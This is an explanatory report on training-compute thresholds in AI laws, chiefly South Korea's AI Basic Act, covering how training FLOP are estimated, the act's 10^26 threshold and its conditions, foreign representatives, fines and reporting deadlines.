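# Training-compute thresholds in AI regulation outside the EU, California and the US federal government

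## What a training-compute threshold is and how to read one

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in a rule on artificial intelligence (AI). A developer that uses more than that number to train a model must usually report or publish safety documents. Sometimes the model is also presumed to pose serious risks, and a few treaty proposals would impose an outright ban. During training, a computer works through large amounts of data and adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The United States government included a threshold in an executive order in October 2023, and the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains another. California, South Korea and New York have since adopted their own.

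The threshold is usually 10^25 or 10^26, a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros. The rules around it differ from law to law, so two laws with the same number can cover different companies.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) defines a FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store decimals. Hardware makers quote a different quantity, operations per second (FLOP/s), which measures how fast a chip or data centre works. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 10^20 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. A slower machine can reach the same total by running for longer.

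Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, a legal summary, mistakenly describes the EU's measure as operations "per second", which is a measure of hardware speed, not of total work. The difference matters because some rules use both quantities. The American order set one threshold at 10^26 operations for models and another at 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. A cluster running continuously at that speed would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

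For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a short formula gives the total before training even starts:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains the factor of six. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working back from the model's error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more.

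Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra computation that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the formula is close. It also matches an example in the European Commission's guidelines. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that example as 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens.

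Many models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that activates 50 billion per token needs about as much compute per token as a dense model with 50 billion, so its total parameter count is a poor guide to whether it crosses a threshold.

The other method calculates the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the training time in seconds, and the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP/s in the common 16-bit format, and language-model training typically reaches 20% to 60% of the peak, according to Erben and colleagues. At 40%, a cluster of 100,000 H100s passes 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. The Commission's guidelines accept either method, according to Bryan Cave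 Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. Erben and colleagues mostly prefer the hardware method for regulation because it doesn't require a company to reveal its model's design or data set size.

Neither method is exact, and when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two results can differ by as much as a factor of two. An outsider who estimates a model's training compute at 8 × 10^25 FLOP therefore can't tell whether it is above a threshold of 10^26, though the developer usually can from its own logs. Epoch AI also warns that some software counts a multiplication fused with an addition as one operation, while chip makers count two. Number formats need not complicate the count, because *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, recommends treating all operations equally, whether the chip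 works in 16 bits or 8.

### Why regulators use the number, and what it misses

Regulators would rather measure what a model can do, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that developers often learn this only after training, or even after release. By then a dangerous model may already have done harm. A developer can work out training compute earlier, from its plans. Compute roughly tracks capability, since bigger training runs have tended to produce better models. It also roughly tracks cost, so a threshold can exclude universities and small firms. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders such as cloud companies could check the figure without seeing trade secrets, though this is mostly only a possibility for now. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical check behind either the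 European or the American threshold; both relied on developers' own reports.

Training compute is also an imprecise guide to capability. It tracks average performance across many tasks but does not reliably predict skill at any one of them, and a regulator worried about biological weapons needs to know about one particular skill. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same level of capability with less compute over time. Late-stage training can also improve a model substantially with little extra compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a counterpart given extra training in reasoning and more time to think before answering. With a small amount of additional compute, the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%.

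Part of that gain came from inference, the computation a model performs when somebody uses it. Existing thresholds leave this out. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU's threshold nor the American one addressed inference, and California's definition likewise lists only training and later modifications of the model. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. The second model would fall below both the EU and California thresholds. Erben and colleagues defend the omission because inference happens downstream, outside the reach of a rule aimed at developers. That seems right when other firms run the model, but less so when the developer runs it and sells access.

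### Three reference points

Most later rules borrow from one of three texts, or react against it.

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It is therefore classed as a model with "systemic risk". The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the text consolidated to 27 July 2026, still gives this threshold.

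US Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) set a reporting threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025).

California's SB 53 copied the order's threshold and its wording on integer or floating-point operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 of these operations. It defines a large frontier developer as one whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Morrison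 Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

The EU threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest, while California's is part of a legal definition. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue in the same notice that its model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties do not apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as one of the most advanced if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In California, a foundation model is a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and not otherwise, whatever its capabilities. This rule is easier to apply than the EU's but less fair to unusual models.

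### Six questions to ask of any compute rule

1. What is the number? One step in the exponent is a factor of ten. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, is four times over the EU's line and less than halfway to California's. A single regime may also use several numbers: the Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all, a status with lighter duties. Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its 10^25 line to 10^26, because the lower figure would sweep in too many models, older ones among them.

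2. Which computation counts? The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* page, which carries the Act's explanatory text, covers whatever is meant to enhance the model before deployment, and names pre-training (the long first phase), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training, usually for a narrower purpose). California adds later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run. This can settle the matter. If late-stage training takes a fifth of the total, roughly the share that Erben and colleagues give for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, then a model whose first phase used 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP ends up above 10^26. Some items remain in dispute. The same study would leave out abandoned experiments, and also synthetic data that other models could reuse, although the recital lists synthetic data by name.

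3. Which other conditions must hold? Where a rule has joint conditions, passing the number is not enough. The 2023 US order had an example in its provisions on foreign customers of American cloud companies: until the Secretary of Commerce decided otherwise, a model fell under them only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 per second. South Korea's law also makes compute one of several joint conditions. In California the model must be a foundation model, broadly trained and adaptable to many tasks, so a specialised weather model would stay outside at any size. The revenue test there decides only who carries the heavier duties; New York's amended law has a revenue test as well.

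4. Who bears the duty? In the EU it is the provider that places the model on the European market, wherever that company has its seat. In California it is whoever has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, so the status can attach before the model exists. Companies that modify somebody else's model need to look closely. The European Commission treats them as providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. California's definition turns on the computing power that a person "has used, or intends to use", which seems to leave out a small firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model.

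5. Who may change the number? The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that pace a tenfold margin lasts about eighteen months. The EU lets the Commission amend its threshold by delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Under the US order the Secretary of Commerce could replace the numbers, which were only defaults. California keeps the decision with its Legislature. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but legislators struck that out to meet opposition, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The state's Department of Technology now has to recommend updates every year, the first by 1 January 2027.

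6. What follows from crossing it? In the EU the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines. The US order asked mainly for reports to the government. In California every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Some treaty proposals go much further and would forbid training above a set number altogether.

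## South Korea: which AI systems the 10^26 rule covers

The training-compute threshold in South Korea's AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI, took effect on 22 January 2026. The rule covers AI systems that are trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, use the most advanced technology of their day, and threaten broad and serious harm to people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the act took effect, the government believed that no model in the world met all three conditions.

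### From the act to the number

The National Assembly passed the act in December 2024 without specifying the compute threshold. Article 32, headed "Obligation to ensure AI safety" in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English edition (2026), applies to AI systems "the cumulative computation of which used for learning is at least the standard" set by presidential decree. The translation of that phrase about computation comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade body that commented on the draft decree in 2025. Providers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, set up a way of managing them, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT (information and communication technology).

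The President signed the decree on 21 January 2026, one day before the act took effect (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, 2026). Article 24 of the decree sets the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations or more (law firm Shin & Kim, *AI Basic Act Update*, 2026). This is the total for all of training. Several accounts, including an English translation of the ministry's own press release, wrongly add "per second".

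Because the threshold is set by decree, the government can change it without going back to parliament. It revised the decree in July 2026, but the changes listed in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) concern public procurement, support for startups and similar matters. A news article of 16 September 2026 on the Korean law and the American debate about slowing AI down, *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (윤, 2026), still gave the threshold as 10^26, with the same two further conditions.

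The duty applies to "AI business operators", which means developers, who build AI and provide it to others, and deployers, who offer products or services based on a developer's AI. People who only use the product have no duties, and the act does not cover AI used solely for national defence or security.

Article 32 regulates systems, while California and the EU regulate models, and industry groups objected to this. A model is the trained component, and several systems, such as a chatbot and a translation app, can run on the same model. CCIA feared that a developer would have to repeat its risk assessment for each system. BSA (2025), a trade body for software companies, pointed out that a single language model can be used in hundreds of systems. Both asked the ministry to apply the duty to models, and CCIA also asked it to exempt fine-tuned versions of a covered model. The ministry seems to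 have kept the word "systems", which 윤 still used in September 2026.

### Three conditions that must all hold

BSA quoted the two further conditions from the ministry's draft safety notice, a lower-ranking rule that accompanied the draft decree. In translation, the system must be built and run with the most advanced AI technologies now in use, and it must risk causing broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety and basic rights. Summaries of the final rule state the same conditions more briefly.

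A 10^26 FLOP threshold alone would cover a weather-forecasting system trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but South Korea's rule probably would not, because a forecast is unlikely to threaten anyone's basic rights on a broad scale.

Under the technology condition, a model should drop out of Korea's rule once better technology overtakes it. This addresses a standard complaint about fixed thresholds. A model's training compute never falls, so a threshold based on compute alone keeps covering the model after it has become ordinary, and the covered group grows as training runs get bigger. But the condition is vague. It names no benchmark, ranking or date, so a developer whose model is a few months behind the leaders can't easily tell whether the rule covers that model.

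The risk condition is also slightly circular. Article 32 requires a company to identify the risks its system poses, but only if those risks are serious. A careful company would therefore have to do much of the assessment to find out whether the article applies.

The extra conditions can only exempt systems above 10^26 FLOP, so a system trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP stays outside Article 32 however dangerous it turns out to be. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model below the EU's threshold. Korea's rule is also less clear than the EU's about who bears the burden of proof. BSA asked Korea for a procedure like the EU's, in which a company could submit test results and technical documents to show that its model posed no grave risk. This suggests that the draft had no such procedure.

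### What changed between the drafts

The ministry presented its first draft of the decree to the National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September 2025 and promised "minimum necessary regulation", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. Nine days later it added two draft notices and five draft guidelines. It opened a revised decree for public comment from 12 November to 22 December.

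The threshold stayed at 10^26 throughout, but the other two conditions apparently moved into the decree. The September text covered systems above the threshold "that meet the standards publicly notified by the Minister of Science and ICT", which left the other conditions to the ministry's lower-ranking documents. CCIA asked the ministry to write all the criteria into the decree for legal certainty. In November the two conditions were still outside it. Shin & Kim's summary of the final text places all three conditions under Article 24 of the decree, and 윤 likewise attributes them to the act and decree. The ministry therefore appears to have done what CCIA asked, whether or not because of its letter. This gives companies more stability, because changing a condition in the decree takes a new decree, while the ministry can amend a notice by itself.

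| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft | Decree in force since 22 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP (Article 23) | 10^26 FLOP (Article 23) | 10^26 FLOP (Article 24) |
| Technology and risk conditions | In the ministry's notice and guidelines | In the ministry's draft notice | In the decree |
| Event that obliges a foreign firm of any size to appoint a representative | An order to take corrective action after a serious safety incident | A request for data after an incident involving its AI service | A fine for disobeying a corrective order |
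| Grace period of at least a year | No fines | No fines | No fines or investigations, except in grave cases |

### High-impact AI is a separate category

The act also regulates "high-impact AI", a term easily confused with "high-performance AI", the usual English name for systems under Article 32. Whether a system is high-impact depends on its use, regardless of its training compute. In the translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*), the term means a system that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area. The listed areas include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, criminal investigation, hiring, lending, transport and the assessment of schoolchildren.

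*'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026) relays a lawyer's account of how to apply the definition of high-impact AI. A company checks whether its AI is used in a listed area, and then how much the AI decides in practice. Software that corrects typing errors in job applications is used in hiring, which is a listed area, but probably isn't high-impact. Software that ranks the applicants probably is, even if a manager signs off the ranking. The company must make this judgement itself before launching the product, and may ask the ministry to confirm the result.

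Articles 33 to 35 set out the duties for high-impact AI, which include human oversight, user protection and keeping records for five years. A small credit-scoring model trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP can therefore be subject to heavy duties. A covered frontier system used to screen job applicants would be subject to both these duties and those under the compute rule. The compute rule does not treat every model with heavy training as high-impact, partly because of its risk condition. BSA quoted that condition in the same letter in which it blurred the two categories by objecting that the rule does treat all such models as high-impact.

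What counts as high-impact AI is still disputed. The decree could have added areas to the act's list, but the ministry chose to add none, according to a critique published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In November 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) was still reporting complaints that companies couldn't tell who bore which duty.

### Foreign companies and their representatives in Korea

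A developer doesn't escape the act by being abroad. It covers foreign companies whose AI systems may affect users in Korea, as Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, explains. Some of them must also appoint a domestic representative, a person or firm in Korea that deals with the ministry on their behalf. Article 36 of the act and Article 29 of the decree impose this on a company that has no address or place of business in Korea and meets any one of these tests:

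- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, or about $662 million at the rate used in International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide from the US government for exporters;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- more than one million Korean users a day on average over the last three months of the previous year;
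- a fine for disobeying one of the ministry's corrective orders.

Only one of these conditions has to be met, whereas Article 32 applies only when all of its conditions are met. None of these conditions mentions compute, so a foreign company may need a representative even if none of its models comes near 10^26 FLOP. The representative's tasks include submitting the safety results that Article 32 requires. If the representative breaks the law, the company that appointed it is responsible.

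BSA objected that the revenue tests count worldwide sales, so a large company with hardly any Korean business could fall under them. It proposed counting only revenue from users in Korea. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported in September 2025 that the ministry justified the tests by saying Korea's network and privacy laws already use the same standards. The newspaper named OpenAI and Google as companies that would need a representative, which could be a Korean law firm. Whether a company needs one depends on whether it already has a place of business in Korea.

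### Whether any model is covered

On 17 September 2025, the ministry told reporters that no Korean or foreign model had reached 10^26 FLOP, though it expected some to do so soon. In January 2026, as the act took effect, Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the government still knew of no model, in Korea or abroad, that met the criteria.

The first statement was about compute alone, while the second was about all the criteria together. The first was bold for foreign models, since developers seldom publish their compute totals. The second could be true even if a foreign model had passed the compute threshold, as long as the ministry thought it failed another condition. Neither report gives the ministry's evidence, and the January statement is almost a year old, which is a long time in this field, so a developer should rely on its own count.

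Korean models are probably still well short of the threshold. The government supports four teams with chips and data to make the country less dependent on foreign AI. In the first half of 2026, the teams produced Motif-3 (Motif Technologies), K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG AI Research), A.X K2 (SK Telecom) and Solar Open2 250B (Upstage). All four models are on Epoch AI's list of notable models, according to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), which gives no compute figures.

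One of the names allows a rough check. If "250B" means 250 billion parameters, as it normally would, then the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D shows how much text Upstage would have needed to reach the threshold:

D = 10^26 ÷ (6 × 2.5 × 10^11) ≈ 6.7 × 10^13

That is 67 trillion tokens, more than four times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is for a dense model. If only a tenth of the parameters are active, it rises to 670 trillion. So Solar Open2 is very unlikely to have passed 10^26 FLOP, although only Upstage can say for certain.

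### Too blunt, or too high

Industry groups mostly objected to using compute at all. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, by ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues that compute measures the resources used to develop a system and reveals little about what happens when people use it. The paper adds that a threshold that suits language models may miss powerful vision models, while a lower one would cover many harmless systems. ITIF would remove the compute threshold from Article 32 and have Korea's AI Safety Institute, a government body, test systems after release, track failures and publish the results.

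On paper, the risk condition exempts harmless systems above the compute threshold. It does not extend the rule to dangerous systems below the threshold, so ITIF's criticism is fair on that point. ITIF's alternative, testing systems after release, would provide useful evidence of how they behave in a hospital or a bank, but it would lose the early warning that a compute threshold provides. Korea could use both the threshold and testing after release.

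CCIA made the same complaint, citing DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. CCIA considered it comparable in capability to models that Korea would regulate, but DeepSeek had trained it with too little compute to be covered. CCIA argued from this that the rule would fall mainly on American companies and might breach Korea's trade commitments. The example is a good one because Korea has no way to designate a capable model below the threshold. The trade argument is weaker, since the threshold is the same for every company and CCIA conceded that the duties were "not onerous" and close to what companies already did voluntarily. BSA worried more about planning, because companies can't know what rules will apply to the model they are about to pay for if the government has to keep updating the threshold.

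The Ministry of Science and ICT justified the threshold mainly by citing foreign rules. Its press release of 12 November 2025, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, cited the American standard of 10^26, California's law and the EU's 10^25. The ministry had earlier traced its figure to a US national security memorandum. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, said in January 2026 that Korea was working from "the most basic level of global consensus". This explains why the ministry chose 10^26 over some other number, but not why compute should be the measure. The ministry came closest to addressing that question when it said in the press release that it could add risk factors for systems that had already met the threshold.

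Other critics thought the threshold was too high. Korea's National Human Rights Commission, a state body, recommended in December 2025 that the ministry lower it to 10^25, because no system in Korea reached 10^26. It also wanted protection for people who are affected by AI but don't use it themselves, such as job applicants, patients and people seeking loans. Unions and civil society groups backed the commission on 29 December in a joint statement, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* (2025), and accused the ministry of listening mainly to industry.

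A threshold of 10^25 FLOP might have changed which Korean models are covered. A model with 250 billion parameters, all of them active, passes 10^25 FLOP after training on 6.7 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a large model. If only a tenth of the parameters are active, it needs 67 trillion tokens and would probably stay below the threshold. The lower threshold would also have covered more foreign models, including older ones, which is why Erben and colleagues wanted the EU to raise its threshold. However, Korea's technology condition would have excluded many of the older models.

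The final decree kept 10^26. The ministry's public reply to its critics was general. Kim called the act a starting point and said parliament had passed it not because it was perfect, but "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going".

That discussion has since reached parliament. On 3 August 2026, ten lawmakers led by Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party introduced a bill that would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports their argument that the present law lacks a proper safety regime for such models. The bill would close the gap that DeepSeek-V3 exposed if the power to designate models didn't depend on compute. In August 2026 it was one of nine recent bills to amend the act, none of which had passed.

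### Fines and the grace period

The largest fine under the act is 30 million won, about $20,300. For a company that just meets the revenue test of 1 trillion won, that is 0.003% of a year's revenue.

If the ministry suspects that a developer has breached Article 32, it may investigate and order the developer to correct the breach. The developer faces a fine only if it disobeys the order. According to Shin & Kim, two other breaches carry a fine without a prior order: failing to tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and failing to appoint a domestic representative. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, finds the maximum fine too small to matter to most medium-sized and large companies and compares it with the EU AI Act's maximum of 35 million euros.

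The ministry is mostly not enforcing the act for now. It announced a grace period of at least one year from 22 January 2026, partly because companies had so little time to prepare. Yoo (2026), in *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*, reported criticism that the decree and guidelines had come too late for companies to prepare. The first plan, in September 2025, suspended only fines. BSA objected that investigations and corrective orders would still burden companies and expose confidential information, and asked the government to suspend Articles 31 to 36 themselves. The ministry partly agreed, and during the grace period it will also refrain from investigations, except in very serious cases such as loss of life or human rights violations.

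The duties have applied since January, so a company whose system met all three conditions today would have to assess its risks and report to the minister. The grace period can't end before 22 January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it, depending on international standards and the market. Lee advises against an extension and recommends that the government phase in enforcement, with higher penalties.

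## South Korea: counting compute and reporting to the ministry

A developer whose system may fall under Article 32 must work out how much computation the training took, which parts of that computation count, whether another company is responsible instead, and what to send to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act and its decree leave most of this to lower-ranking documents. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the law firm Baker Botts' account of the September 2025 drafts, describes two levels of documents below the decree: notices, which specify how to comply, and, below them, guidelines, which do not bind companies but should shape practice.

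The act and decree have applied since 22 January 2026. The ministry released its safety guidelines the same day as a reference document that it may revise, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*. It published drafts of the binding notice on Article 32 in September 2025 and July 2026. The latest report, *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (박, 2026), said on 29 October 2026 that the ministry had not yet adopted the notice. For now, developers have a binding duty but only advisory instructions for carrying it out.

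### Three ways to count

The draft guidelines of September 2025 offered three methods for measuring cumulative compute, which Baker Botts lists as theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical estimation, and hardware logs. The names match techniques that developers already use, so what each method involves is fairly clear.

To make a theoretical estimate from a model's design, the developer applies the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D to the main training run and adds a separate figure for each later stage. This requires no machine records, so a company can do it years afterwards. It works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many trial answers and learns from their scores. Generating each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and a developer that counts only the text used to update the model will miss those operations.

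A statistical estimate uses samples or comparisons. The developer might measure the operations in a few hundred training steps and scale up to the whole run, but the result will be inaccurate if later steps use much longer documents than the sampled ones. The developer might instead infer the total from similar models whose compute is known, which needs the least information but gives the roughest estimate.

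The hardware method works only if the logs are complete, including those of any cloud company that supplied the chips. The developer also needs the right peak speed. Chip makers often advertise a peak speed for a "sparse" mode that is twice the ordinary one, and a developer that uses it by mistake will double its total.

The methods can give different totals even when applied correctly. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. If a developer repeats the whole forward calculation, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. A run that totals 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula would then total almost 1.07 × 10^26 in the logs, which is over the threshold. Logs also include crashed runs and repeated work, which the formula leaves out.

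Baker Botts lists the methods without ranking them. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), the draft guidelines also covered the evidence that a company must supply with its results. A developer near 10^26 should therefore probably use two methods and keep the calculations for both. The draft guidelines also covered when to count compute, which matters if a developer keeps training a model after release.

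### Which computation counts

Under Article 3(2) of the July 2026 draft notice, the compute count includes all training-related computation, "including data preprocessing and fine-tuning", but a company may leave out computation that did not materially contribute to an actual improvement in the AI's performance. BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), the software trade body's comments on the draft, quotes both provisions.

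Preprocessing is an unusual item to name. Removing duplicate web pages takes very little computation, but many developers now use one AI model to grade or rewrite the training text for another. A model with 400 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens this way uses about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 12% of the threshold. The quoted words don't mention synthetic data, which the EU's recital lists, but "all training-related computation" seems broad enough to include it.

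The exception is harder to apply. BSA objects that the draft does not define a material contribution, and several ordinary cases show why that matters:

- A training run that crashes and yields nothing usable is probably out.
- A small experiment that shows the developer which settings to use adds nothing to the final model directly, but the final model is better because of it.
- Repeating calculations to save memory doesn't improve the model at all, so a company could argue for subtracting it. That would bring the hardware logs back into line with the formula.
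- Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may leave its test scores unchanged or slightly lower. Read literally, the exception might let a company exclude it, which would be odd in a rule about safety.

The second case involves the most compute for some developers, and the draft gives them room to decide it in their own favour. Erben and colleagues would also leave abandoned experiments out of the EU's count, so the Korean exception is not strange. But an auditor could check the category they proposed against a list of runs, while "material contribution" requires a judgement about cause and effect, which the company will make about its own model.

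### When a company that modifies a model becomes responsible

The duty normally falls on the company that trained the AI. Under Article 3(1) of the draft notice, it also falls on a company whose "substantial modification" brings a previously uncovered AI under the rule. That company must meet all the requirements of Article 32, including assessing risks from training that someone else did.

The draft doesn't define "substantial modification" either, but the January 2026 guidelines give examples. Eichen lists retraining a third or more of the parameters (the article prints "retaining", evidently a typo), fine-tuning that changes the system's scope or risks, changing its architecture, combining it with high-impact AI, and deploying it in a way that widens its use.

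The first example counts parameters, whereas the EU's similar one-third rule for modifiers measures training compute. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, even when it uses less than a thousandth of the original compute. A popular cheaper technique trains only a small set of added parameters and would probably fall below a third. So two companies that teach a model the same skill could get different answers because they chose different techniques.

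A modification can bring a system into scope by adding enough computation to pass 10^26 FLOP, or by adding the required risk to a system already above that threshold. Suppose a general model has passed the threshold, but its developer reasonably concludes that it poses no broad risk to life or basic rights. A company that builds the model into hospital equipment could then meet the risk condition without training anything.

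BSA concentrates on the first route. Fine-tuning somebody else's model does not give a company access to that model's training data, design, test results or known weaknesses. Yet if the extra training takes the model over the threshold, the company must assess risks across the whole life cycle, while the original developer has no such duty because its own model stayed below.

The objection about missing information is valid, though the situation should be rare. Raising a model's total from 9 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 FLOP of further training, which is far beyond a small company's budget. The company would also need to know the original total, and it can't consult another firm's hardware logs. Unless the developer publishes the figure, the company has to rely on a theoretical or statistical estimate, which may be wrong by more than the compute it plans to add. Ordinary businesses seem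 more likely to be caught by the second route, because it requires no training budget.

BSA asks the ministry to limit a modifier's duty to the risks its own changes create, and not to hold the original developer automatically responsible for those changes. That would be fairer to both, but it would leave nobody responsible under Article 32 for risks already in the original model. A duty to share information would address those risks better. The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large Korean companies, has proposed such a duty for high-impact AI. According to 박, developers now only have to make an effort to supply material to the companies that use their systems, and the federation wants to require them to hand over their risk-management plans. The ministry could impose a similar duty for models near the compute threshold.

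### Assessing and reducing the risks

Once a system is in scope, its developer needs a standing programme for managing risk. Under the January guidelines, as Eichen explains them, the developer looks for systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and possible misuse. It draws on research, past incidents and red-team testing, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. It then weighs each risk by its severity, likelihood and frequency, and by how well the company can manage it.

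This assessment must be made by people from several disciplines who are independent of the development, business and marketing teams. They document it and update it every quarter. The company then ranks the risks, plans a response to each, and sends the plans for approval, with more serious risks going to a higher level. After carrying out a plan, it repeats the assessment to check that the response worked. These steps resemble what large AI companies already do under their own safety policies, though a company without a separate safety team would have to create one.

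The definition of risk determines how much the developer must look for, and it seems to have widened. According to Bae, Kim & Lee, the September 2025 draft notice limited risk to technically foreseeable cases. The definition BSA quotes from the 2026 draft has no such limit and covers the possibility and potential severity of harm to life, bodily safety or basic rights across the whole life cycle. The January guidelines, however, still refer to reasonably foreseeable risks.

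### Reporting deadlines

The developer sends the ministry routine reports, which describe the risk assessment and safety measures, and incident reports when something goes wrong. Accounts of the Korean rules often confuse the deadlines for the two, partly because the ministry replaced the deadline it first set for incident reports.

| Report | Deadline | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| First safety results | Three months after confirming that the system is covered | September 2025 draft notice; January 2026 guidelines |
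| Updated results | One month after a change that raises the risk, or after finding a new risk | September 2025 draft notice; January 2026 guidelines |
| Regular results | Every year | September 2025 draft notice |
| Serious incident, single report | Seven days after the incident | September 2025 draft notice only |
| Incident, first report | 24 hours after learning of it | January 2026 guidelines; July 2026 draft notice |
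| Incident, first response | Seven days | January 2026 guidelines; July 2026 draft notice |
| Incident, outcome | 15 days | January 2026 guidelines; July 2026 draft notice |

In the July draft, the last two periods run from the date of the first report. A developer that learns of an incident at noon on 1 March and reports it at noon on 2 March must describe its first response by 9 March and the outcome by 17 March. The last report must give the cause, the scale of the damage, the steps taken to remove any remaining danger and a plan to prevent a repeat.

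The three-month period for routine results starts when the company determines that its system meets the criteria, so a company that is slow to decide gets more time. The guidance on when to count compute may limit this, but starting the period at the end of training or at release would be simpler to enforce.

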